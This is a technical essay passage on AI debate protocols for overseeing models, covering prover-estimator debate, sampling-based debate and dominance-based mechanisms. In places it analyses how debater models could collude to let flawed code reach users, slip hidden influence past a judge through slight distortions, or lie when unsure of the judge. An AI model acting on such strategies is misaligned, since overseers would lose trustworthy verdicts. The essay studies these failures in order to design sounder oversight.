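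Above 2, a chain of doubts could instead lead both debaters to go easy, starting from the possibility of meeting a rare opponent that always goes easy because it can't find flaws. Attacking is no longer protected by being the cautious choice, because each debater now prefers to attack only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to attack.

Repeated debates make collusion easier. Irving and colleagues point out that memory of past debates doesn't change optimal play in a zero-sum game, but this no longer holds once s is positive. With s = 0.1, both debaters can go easy in every round and threaten to attack forever after a betrayal. A betrayal earns 1 once and nothing afterwards, while continued collusion earns 0.1 a round. If the debaters expect at least a 90% chance of another round after each one, colluding is an equilibrium, even though attacking is dominant in a single debate.

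### Where a shared benefit could come from

The most direct source is a goal other than winning. For example, two models might both want flawed code to reach users, which neither can achieve if the other exposes the flaw. The effect depends on the size of this benefit relative to the reward for winning. Doubling the debate rewards halves s, which can make attacking dominant again. In Bergemann and colleagues' peer scoring, by contrast, larger rewards did not change the threshold for honesty.

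A debater with s below 1 should attack no matter what it suspects about its opponent's goals. Those suspicions matter only to a debater that would itself like to collude. A debater with an s of 1.5 still attacks if more than a third of its possible opponents care only about winning. A developer could therefore train debaters against a mix of opponents that includes enough who care only about winning, as long as the debaters can't tell which ones they are.

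Copies of one model might also care about each other's rewards. In an exactly zero-sum debate this can't produce a benefit from going easy, because the copies' rewards add up to zero whatever they do. But it makes the contest matter less and magnifies any outside benefit. Suppose each copy gains b from going easy together and counts the other's payoff at a weight of w. Dividing the payoffs by the reduced stake gives

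s = b(1 + w)/(1 − w).

With b = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 gives s = 0.3, which is harmless in a single debate. A weight of 0.9 gives s = 1.9.

Different beliefs about the judge can have a similar effect. If neither debater attacks, and each is 75% sure that the judge will favour its side, each expects 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 from going easy. This disagreement can't raise s above 1, since no debater can be more than certain of winning, but it becomes a problem when a lone attack may fail. If a debater thinks that attacking a passive opponent wins only 70% of the time, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from attacking, so going easy looks better. By contrast, overconfidence about a debate in which both sides attack makes attacking more attractive.

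Language models have shown beliefs that clash in this way. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models and asked each debater to bet privately on its chance of winning. Confidence averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Private information can make both sides confident in some debates, but if they shared a prior, their average confidence would still have to be 50%. Models debating identical copies were also overconfident. Telling them their chance was exactly 50% removed the extreme cases, though their confidence still rose to 57.1%. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and a model's stated bet may not reflect the belief it acts on.

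Without a shared prior, an equilibrium must meet a much stricter condition to survive small doubts about payoffs. Oyama and Tercieux (2009), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, prove that for almost all games, it must be the game's only rationalizable outcome. "Both attack" meets this condition when s is below 1, but not when s is between 1 and 2. The coin tosses in the two-step argument also fail it, because disputing either step is rationalizable. B can still secure its 50% by tossing the coin, but an observer can no longer count on B to do so. A security strategy protects a debater only against its opponent, so a debater that misjudges how the judge will rule may choose the wrong strategy.

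### A second goal that costs nothing

Going easy on an opponent works only if the opponent does the same, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a second goal that a debater can pursue alone while still winning. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose accurate evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also hints at neglect. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but the debater has also influenced the judge's belief about the cause, which the debate was not meant to settle.

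Holland and colleagues analyse this possibility in doubly-efficient debate. A debater can distort its reports so slightly that checking any single step would not catch it. Each report reveals little about the hidden matter, but the information accumulates over a long debate, and the chance of winning barely changes. Larger distortions reveal more but give the opponent grounds to object.

Their partial remedy lets the opponent also challenge a pattern across several recent steps, so that small deviations in the same direction add up to a detectable one. The judge has to do more work to check such a challenge. The remedy limits the strategy they study but doesn't ensure that a transcript conveys nothing else.

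Higher stakes discourage collusion because a debater that goes easy on its opponent gives up a likely win. They have little effect on which of two winning arguments a debater chooses. Either choice is about equally likely to win, so even a faint preference can decide which argument the judge hears.

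## Prover-estimator debate: a guarantee that depends on knowing the opponent

Doubly-efficient debate gives the honest side a strategy that works against every opponent, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. Recursive debate takes less work. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a human can judge the remaining subclaim. But a debater can defend a false claim with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

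### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly check with a standard test that it isn't. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. The opponent would have to factor x to dispute the right one at every split, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. After three splits, an opponent that picks at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having chosen the false subclaim every time.

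This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in which such arguments seemed possible for every physics question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim and repeats the process until they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support their answer. Honest arguments can look the same to a judge, because a dishonest opponent can also insist that a long, correct argument must contain an error somewhere.

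### Betting on probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between a *prover* and an *estimator*. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and splits its claims into subclaims. The estimator only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The designer fixes the number of splits, d, and a number ρ that sets how fast the stakes grow.

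1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, which also determines whether the current claim counts as true (1) or false (0).
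4. If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake. If it said "too high", it earns the negative of that amount. "Right" earns nothing.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the current claim. The stake starts at 1/ρ^d and grows by a factor of ρ each round.
6. After d splits, a human judges the remaining claim, and the prover's last bet is settled against that verdict at a stake of 1.

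The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so the game is zero-sum.

In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.9, while the claim that x is prime has a probability of 0, and these probabilities are consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it earns nothing.

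### Stability

An honest prover also needs protection. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0. If it rates the subclaims accurately, its probabilities contradict each other and the prover wins its bet. If it stays consistent by misjudging some subclaims, the prover takes the worst error into the next round. But the estimator could spread one large error so thinly over many subclaims that no single bet is worth much.

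To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's splits to be *ρ-stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination.

Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that more than half do. Two errors among the favourable studies would overturn it. In the worst case, exactly two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong. Each favourable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, while the claim is wrong with probability 1. The claim's error probability is four times that of each favourable study, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain the same value for a two-thirds majority in general. If only seven studies were favourable, a single error would overturn the claim, and ρ would be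 7.

With ρ = 4, an estimator that is completely wrong about a claim must be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, by at least 1/16 on some claim below that, and so on. The error shrinks by at most a factor of 4 per round while the stake grows by a factor of 4, so the honest prover's possible gain never shrinks.

The protocol has more trouble with proofs, because every step must hold. If an argument has twelve such steps, ρ is 12, and the protocol loses its advantage over searching every branch. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in a comment that it did not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on evidence. They also corrected an error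 in the main theorem that came from defining stability through conditional probabilities, and the definition above is the corrected one from July 2026.

### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem assumes that the prover has a strategy that answers every subclaim correctly and uses only stable splits. Each of these conditions may fail on a share γ of questions. On at least 1 − 2γ of questions, honest play then earns an expected payoff of at least

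1/ρ^(d+1)

against every estimator, however powerful.

The soundness theorem concerns dishonest provers. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The designer can make η as small as they like, but the proven bound on the estimator's size grows in proportion to 1/η². It also grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. At q = 12 this factor is about 800 billion. Drawing on many pieces of evidence therefore can require a very large estimator, even though it helps stability.

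Soundness doesn't require stability. If a true claim has only unstable support, the prover loses, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe.

Together, these results give a theorem about approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover commits first and each side's payoff is within α of the best available to it. Suppose η = ε/ρ^(d+1), α < η, and provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction η of questions. Then the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε.

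This accuracy is an average over questions, so a prover that is right 90% of the time could still be wrong about almost everything in one narrow field. Li and colleagues remove this limitation in a newer protocol for the same problems.

### An estimator built for one prover

The honest prover has a single strategy that works against every estimator, so its guarantee doesn't depend on what the prover believes. Soundness guarantees only that, for each prover, some estimator can keep it in check.

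The proof shows why. It constructs an estimator for a fixed prover, starting with the same probability for every combination of subclaims. If a test computed with a few calls to that prover can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth on average, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. This step repeats until no such test finds more than a tiny difference, which takes a limited number of adjustments. The tests include the prover's own bets, so the prover can't profit much from betting.

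Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. It shows only that a good estimator exists, and training has to find one.

A different prover may take the debate to other claims, or notice an error that the first prover never exploited. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 3, and the estimator has adapted to a dishonest prover whose final claims are true 90% of the time, so it gives those claims a probability of 0.9. A second dishonest prover avoids the flaw slightly more often, and its final claims are true 90.4% of the time. If it always bets that 0.9 is too low, its average reward is 0.004. An honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.0039, so a dishonest prover can now do as well as an honest one. A prover that always avoids the flaw would get 0.1, about 26 times the honest guarantee.

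In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving accepted that a much stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. Irving's answer is to use similar models and let the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context, so that "B [the estimator] knows what A [the prover] knows". A developer can arrange this more easily during training than when models from different companies interact.

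### Very small margins

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a target accuracy of 90%, ε is 0.02. The relevant amounts are then:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Stake in the final round | 1 |
| Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | 0.0039 |
| Reduction in the payoff bound if the prover lies on 10% of questions | 0.0004 |
| Permitted distance from equilibrium (α) | 0.00008 |

The last figure, 0.00008, is a fifth of the one above it because the proof has to divide the penalty for lying among several sources of error. The prover may lack a correct or stable argument on at most the same fraction of questions, about one in 12,800. Multiplying all the rewards by 256 wouldn't help, because the errors in them would also grow by a factor of 256.

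The judge's mistakes can easily be larger than this. In the completeness proof, the honest prover bets in every round, even when the estimator is right. If the human misjudges 1% of final claims and the estimator has rated them all correctly at 0 or 1, this strategy loses 0.01 on average in the final round, more than twice the guaranteed payoff. The prover could avoid the loss by calling those estimates right, but a dishonest prover has no reason to be so cautious. If it can steer 0.4% of debates to a false claim that the human will accept and the estimator rates at 0, it earns as much as the honest prover is guaranteed. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side in their debates often won only if judges were at least 99% confident about the smallest claims, a requirement that the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

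Random noise is a problem even when the judge is always right. Bets against a well-calibrated probability of 0.9 average out to zero, but individual results have a standard deviation of 0.3. Measuring the average payoff with a standard error of 0.00008 would take about 15 million debates. In the simpler debate game of Kenton and colleagues, the reward was the average of eight votes by the judge, so a single changed vote moved it by 0.125, which is 32 times the honest prover's guaranteed payoff in prover-estimator debate.

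Zero-sum payoffs still limit how much doubts about beliefs can matter, but the limit may be too loose. With the slightly larger payoffs here, the 20ε bound of Gensbittel and colleagues guarantees that the game's value stays within 0.00008 only if the players' doubt about the facts is at most about three in a million.

All of these are worst-case figures. A trained prover might be accurate much further from equilibrium, but the theorem wouldn't be the reason.

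### Seeing the other player's strategy through noise

In the Stackelberg theorem, the estimator responds to the prover's exact strategy. In practice, the estimator learns about the prover from past debates, and training may have changed the prover since then. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first player's choice can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

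Suppose an author chooses whether to write a report carefully or hastily, and a reviewer chooses whether to skim or audit it. The author's payoff comes first:

| | Reviewer skims | Reviewer audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful author** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Hasty author** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the reviewer can see how the author worked, the author's best choice is to be careful, because the reviewer will then skim. But suppose the reviewer's impression is wrong 1% of the time. If the author were certain to be careful, the reviewer would dismiss any sign of haste as a false impression and skim anyway, so the author would gain by being hasty. In the only equilibrium without randomization, the author is hasty and the reviewer audits, just as if the reviewer saw nothing.

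Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding randomized strategies. The example also has an equilibrium in which the author is careful 99% of the time and the reviewer audits about half of the reports that look hasty. The outcome is almost the same as with perfect observation. In a laboratory test of a similar game, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in typical games, at least one outcome of the noise-free game survives when a little noise is added. They add that this depends crucially on the payoffs being typical. Win-or-lose debates, however, often have ties in their payoffs.

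Bagwell's argument has little force in zero-sum games. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a randomized strategy does at least as well as in the game with simultaneous moves. In a zero-sum game the leader gets the same payoff either way, so there is no advantage for noise to remove. The follower, however, can gain by seeing the leader's actual move. *2 × 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations* (Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie, 2022) proves that a noisy view of the move gives the follower a payoff between what it would get with no view and with a perfect one. In the two-step argument from the previous section, a debater that sees where the flaw is always wins, one that sees nothing wins half the time, and one whose view is 90% reliable wins 90% of the time, so the advantage shrinks gradually as noise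 increases instead of disappearing with the slightest noise.

The estimator is in the follower's position, so slightly outdated knowledge of the prover may harm its performance only slightly. But with margins of 0.00008, even a small loss can matter. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers followers that have seen only a limited number of the leader's moves, and gives a zero-sum example in which the leader benefits from their uncertainty. The prover could benefit from the estimator's uncertainty in the same way.

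The minimax theorem implies that some random mixture of estimators secures the game's value without any knowledge of the prover. However, the soundness theorem limits a prover's payoff only after the estimator has adapted to that prover. It doesn't show that the game's value is low enough to deter lying when the estimator doesn't know the prover. It also doesn't show that a model of practical size could learn the mixture.

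### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, as prover and estimator to debate multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Over up to 100 iterations, they updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth, in line with the theory that the estimator should adapt to each version of the prover.

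Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its forecasting errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the start of training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 0.5.

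Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't reliably produce equilibria that models can learn. This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the models were too small to split claims sensibly, the debates were shallow, and nothing measured obfuscation directly. They also conclude that the provers exploited weaknesses in the estimator, but that is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed.

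Guan and Hou also changed the rewards. In the original protocol, the estimator loses what the prover gains. In their version, the estimator minimized its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the larger models' verdict on each subclaim, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The estimator also received a verdict on every subclaim, whereas the protocol is meant for problems in which many subclaims are too hard to check.

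Larger models have done better with simpler rules, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but the critic there didn't have to estimate probabilities.

### Failure to learn and fragility to beliefs

Models can fail to reach an equilibrium even when neither has any doubt about the other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives examples in which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters could after a fixed number of mistakes. The debaters in these examples don't know how the judge decides and have to infer it from the verdicts. Wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. For any constant m above 1, there are problems that take m mistakes to learn from a reliable judge but at least a constant multiple of m × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate can approach the share of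 wrong feedback.

Fragility to beliefs is a different failure, in which a pair of models has learned to play well together but the estimator does badly against a prover it didn't expect. The uncertainty is about what the prover does and knows, and needn't involve long chains of beliefs about beliefs. Guan and Hou's models never trained well enough to test for this failure. An experimenter with a successfully trained pair could freeze the estimator, test it against provers from other training runs, and train a fresh estimator against each of those provers. If the frozen estimator concedes more than the fresh ones, the difference measures how much the protocol depends on knowing the opponent.

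## Dominance-based guarantees and what they cost

The estimator in prover-estimator debate needs a strategy fitted to its opponent, whereas a player with a dominant strategy can use it against any opponent. In economics, a *mechanism* is a set of rules that a designer chooses. Börgers and Li (2018) explain that mechanisms with dominant strategies are appealing because players don't have to think about each other's motives or rationality. But dominance-based guarantees vary in strength, and the weaker ones still depend on some beliefs.

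### Strict, weak and ex post guarantees

A strategy is *strictly dominant* if it does better than every other strategy, whatever the other players do. Passing a sound answer in the two-reviewer game is an example. A strategy is *weakly dominant* if, compared with each other strategy, it never does worse and sometimes does better. Börgers and Li note that mechanism designers call a strategy "dominant" if it is optimal whatever the others do, even if another strategy always ties with it.

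In an *ex post equilibrium*, each player's strategy is best whatever information the others have, provided that the others follow their own equilibrium strategies. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) studies a choice between a safe and a risky option that shows how this differs from dominance. Suppose two models each hold half the evidence on whether to release a piece of software, and each half is a number between −1 and 1. Releasing the software is worth the sum of the two numbers to each model, and holding it back is worth 0. Each model reports its number, and the developer releases the software if the reports add up to more than 0.

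If B reports honestly, A should too, whatever B's evidence is, so A doesn't need to estimate what that evidence is likely to be. But if B reports 0.4 more than its evidence supports, A does better to report 0.4 less than its own evidence supports. A therefore still has to trust B to be honest.

The two guarantees coincide when each model's payoff depends only on its own information, which economists call *private values*. B's report can then affect A's payoff, but whether the report is true cannot, and any report B could make would be honest given some information B might have had. Models that check a shared claim rarely have private values, because one model's evidence bears on whether the other is right. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* shows that when bidders' values depend on each other's information, the standard auctions designed to elicit honest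 bids generally have no dominant strategies, and many of their equilibria are inefficient.

### Recognising a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy is of little use to a player that can't tell it is dominant. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For a bidder who values the item at $10, bidding $10 is dominant. Bidding $11 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and the bidder then pays more than the item is worth. To see this, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. A bidder who looks only at the range of outcomes sees that a bid of $11 might win the item for $8, while a bid of $10 might win nothing.

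An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, avoids this difficulty. While the price is below $10, quitting pays 0, and staying in with a plan to quit at $10 pays at least 0. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where another strategy would first depart from it, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of continuing. Li ran a laboratory experiment with three pairs of mechanisms, where the two mechanisms in each pair should lead to the same outcome. People played the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obviously dominant, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

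Misunderstanding the rules can explain these mistakes, but wrong beliefs about opponents can't, since a dominant strategy is best under any such belief. For example, a bidder who thinks the winner of the second-price auction pays the third-highest bid has a good reason to bid more than $10. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that remain dominant when a player confuses its game with any other that offers it the same moves and the same possible outcomes.

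Li also proves that if every player has an obviously dominant strategy, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. This would help against collusion between models, but it assumes that the mechanism covers the whole interaction, with no later favours between the players.

Telling players that honesty is dominant may not be enough to convince them. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that Google incorrectly advertised an early version of its ad auction as making honesty dominant, apparently by mistake. A model given such an assurance in its instructions also has some reason to doubt it.

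### Guarantees that hold for any beliefs

A designer who doesn't know what the players believe could ask them. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, observe that this makes the popularity of simple dominant-strategy rules puzzling, because a designer who assumes less seems to have reason to ask more, up to the players' entire hierarchies of beliefs.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, give one reason to prefer simple rules. If a designer wants one particular outcome for each state of the facts, and wants to get it in equilibrium whatever the players believe about each other, then honesty must be best for A even when A is certain of B's evidence, whether A is sure it is −0.5 or sure it is 0.2. This is the ex post condition, so requiring that condition adds no further restriction. Bergemann and Morris show that the two requirements are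 also equivalent when the designer can make any payments, though the equivalence can fail when payments have to balance, as they do in a zero-sum debate.

Chung and Ely consider a seller who knows how likely each combination of bidders' values is, but not what the bidders believe. In their example, one bidder values an item at 4 or 9 and the other at 5 or 11:

| | First bidder: 4 | First bidder: 9 |
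|---|---|---|
| **Second bidder: 11** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Second bidder: 5** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best dominant-strategy auction offers the item to the second bidder for 11 and, if that bidder declines, to the first for 9. It earns an average of 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.1, whatever the bidders believe. A more complicated mechanism might earn more by letting them bet on each other's values, but Chung and Ely find a set of beliefs under which no mechanism earns more than 7.1. A seller who judges each mechanism by its worst case therefore loses nothing by using the dominant-strategy auction.

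Under those beliefs, a first bidder with the low value thinks there is a 2/5 chance that the second bidder's value is high. The seller, who knows the table, puts this chance at 1/2, so a bet with the first bidder looks profitable. But any bet they would both accept also attracts a first bidder with the high value, who would pretend to have the low one. Averaged over both kinds of first bidder, the seller's probability is 2/5, the same as the low-value bidder's, so the seller can't expect to make money.

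The general result requires the distribution of values to be *regular*, which roughly means that the seller would never want to take the item away from a bidder because that bidder's value rose. Chung and Ely give an irregular example in which the best dominant-strategy auction earns 6 but, whatever the seller thinks the bidders believe, some other mechanism earns more by at least a fixed amount. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a comment on Chung and Ely's article, disputes their argument even in the regular case and discusses side bets.

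In the two-reviewer game, making flagging dominant took about twice as many audits as making it risk-dominant. In return, the developer no longer needs to know what the reviewers expect of each other.

Bergemann and colleagues construct a rule of this robust kind for a weak monitor that oversees a stronger model. The monitor can't do the task and may also be biased, but it can see the stronger model's bias, and it picks that model's reward schedule from a menu. For every combination of biases and facts, the monitor has only one best choice, and under the schedule it picks, the stronger model's only best choice is the action the human wants. The designer doesn't need to know either bias, but the construction assumes that the monitor observes the stronger model's bias correctly and that payoffs have a simple quadratic form.

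### A debate that samples for errors

Li and colleagues designed their debate protocol for the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but without the need to know the opponent:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims and says which of them are true. An agreed rule for combining them has to give Alice's answer, or Alice loses.
3. Bob either shows that the result is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one subclaim at random.
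4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim. After d splits, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if the human agrees with Alice's answer to it.

Suppose Alice claims that more than half of 120 studies support a statistical assumption, and names 80 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 60 studies support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 20 of the 80. Without knowing which ones these are, Bob can pick one of the 80 at random and have at least a 20/80 = 1/4 chance of finding an error.

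For other combining rules, Bob's probabilities come from a quantity in computer science, the *fractional block sensitivity* ρ. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the main claim. Bob weights the subclaims so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight of all subclaims is as small as possible. That total is ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the main claim is false, the subclaims Alice answered falsely form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the main claim. Together they weigh at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

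In the example, each of the 80 studies has a weight of 1/20, so ρ = 4. If the claim also depended on one key experiment, that experiment would need a weight of 1, because an error there would be enough to reverse the claim. This would raise ρ to 5, and Bob would check the key experiment one time in five.

If Alice had said that 50 of 99 studies support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 would need a weight of 1, so ρ would be 50. With a limit of 4, Bob could object and win. The judge can check the objection by reapplying the combining rule, without finding out which studies are sound, so Bob can't win with a false objection.

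When Bob lands on a false subclaim, it becomes the claim that Alice has to defend in the next round, and the same argument applies. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a lie reaches the judge with probability at least

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

One run is therefore weak evidence, but the chance that a lie survives 292 independent runs is at most (63/64)²⁹², or about 1%. Each run takes one human judgement, whereas checking every final claim would take about 1.7 million judgements if each claim had 120 subclaims. The bound holds for each question, not just on average.

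The protocol doesn't make the flaw easier to find in the factoring example, where a dishonest debater claims that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Each range is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 10. With a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately. With a limit of 10, Alice may continue, but Bob's chance of finding the flaw after three splits is only 1 in 1,000, the same as with random picking.

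Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn the judge's opinions only by asking for them. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final claims are different, then keeping the error rate at or below ε takes at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1% error rate, that is 63. The bound applies even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the full tree of subclaims. However the checker chooses m final claims to ask about, some set of errors would overturn the main claim and yet has at most an m/64 chance of including one of them.

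The difference between 63 and 292 comes from repeating a random test until it is reliable. A protocol could get below the bound only by using something about how the judge decides, as classical results on interactive proofs do for computer programs. Li and colleagues think adapting these methods to human judges is implausible, since one would essentially have to "read the code" behind their judgements, but they leave open whether another approach could get below the bound.

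### What "dominant" covers

Li and colleagues describe honest, correct play as a dominant strategy for each debater. This is true of Alice when she chooses which answer to defend. If she gives the right answer and splits it suitably, she wins every run, whatever Bob does. Honesty is even obviously dominant for her, because its worst outcome is a win.

Bob's position is weaker. When Alice lies, random sampling guarantees Bob at least a 1/64 chance of winning each run, but a Bob that knows where the false subclaims are can win every time. Sampling is therefore Bob's security strategy in a single run, but not a dominant one. Over 292 runs it becomes nearly dominant, because Bob has a 99% chance of catching the lie at least once, and a better strategy can add at most one percentage point.

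The side with the false position has no reason to be honest. If a developer assigns Alice a false answer to defend and she labels every subclaim correctly, the labels won't support her answer and she loses at once. Lying gives her at least a small chance of winning, and a good one if Bob is careless. Similarly, when Alice is right and plays well, Bob loses whatever he does, so he gains nothing by conceding. Irving and colleagues hoped that both models would try to tell the truth, but the theorems guarantee only a correct verdict. A developer therefore can't rely on the theorems to make the loser's arguments informative.

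Ties complicate this further. If Alice is honest, every Bob loses, so a Bob that always picks the first study on the list does as well as any other. Against this Bob, Alice can lie about the other studies and still win every time. Careless checking is thus a best response to honesty, and lying is a best response to careless checking, so both are rationalizable. By the strict standard of the structure theorem, honesty isn't a robust prediction, even though it is dominant.

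This matters less than it might seem, because lying to a careless Bob is not an equilibrium. Bob would gain by sampling. Alice would also have to be certain that Bob is careless. If she assigns any positive probability b to Bob sampling properly, a lie loses a single run with probability at least b/64, while honesty never loses. Over 292 runs, the probability that a lie loses rises to about 0.99b.

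A developer can remove even this doubt when the combining rule is simple. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are true to carry out his strategy, so an ordinary program could calculate the weights and do the sampling. Alice would then face a random audit instead of another model, so there would be no opponent whose beliefs could matter.

### Doubt about play and doubt about payoffs

The guarantee still assumes that the debaters want to win and understand how their rewards depend on the verdict, that the judge's answers are right, and that Alice can find a suitable way to split the question. These assumptions concern payoffs and abilities, and dominance does not make them more likely to hold.

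Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0, and Alice must choose between defending the true answer and a false one over 292 runs:

| What Alice believes | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Bob will sample properly | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| There is a 50% chance that Bob will be careless | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| There is a 60% chance that the judge shares a misconception that favours the false answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
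| There is a 50% chance that Bob will be careless, and Alice gains an extra 1 if the judge accepts the false answer | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If Alice cares only about winning, doubt about Bob's play never makes lying attractive, and neither does doubt about Bob's goals, which affect Alice only through what Bob does. Doubt about the judge can, because it changes how likely Alice thinks honesty is to win. Alice then lies even while predicting Bob's behaviour perfectly. The last row combines the two kinds of doubt. Once Alice has a private reason to want the false answer accepted, honesty is no longer dominant, and beliefs about Bob become decisive again.

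Occasional random mistakes by the judge are also a problem, because the protocol depends on repetition. If the judge gets 1% of final claims wrong, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 292 runs. The developer therefore can't treat a single loss as proof of a lie and has to compare loss rates. Honest debaters would lose 1% of runs and dishonest ones at least 2.5%, and telling the two apart with 99% reliability takes about 1,500 runs. No number of runs is enough if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

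The protocol can settle a question only if a suitable split exists. If the only argument for a true claim is a chain of twelve steps at each of three levels, ρ is 12. A developer that keeps the limit at 4 rejects this true claim. Raising the limit to 12 lets Alice defend it, but the chance of catching a lie falls to 1 in 1,728 per run, so 99% reliability takes about 8,000 runs.

### Rules that no such guarantee can support

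When players care about the decision itself, honesty may be dominant only under trivial rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers decisions without payments in which at least three outcomes are possible, the rule involves no randomness and players may rank the outcomes in any order. In these cases, honesty is dominant for everyone only if one player dictates the result. For example, in an ordinary vote among three repair plans, a model whose favourite has no chance can gain by voting for its second choice.

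A designer might require only that the outcome be right whenever nobody plays a dominated strategy. *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (2025) recounts Börgers's 1995 result that even this requirement leads to dictatorship under mild conditions if the mechanism is finite and doesn't randomize. The paper proves that finite mechanisms with some randomness can do better in certain cases, though they have limits too.

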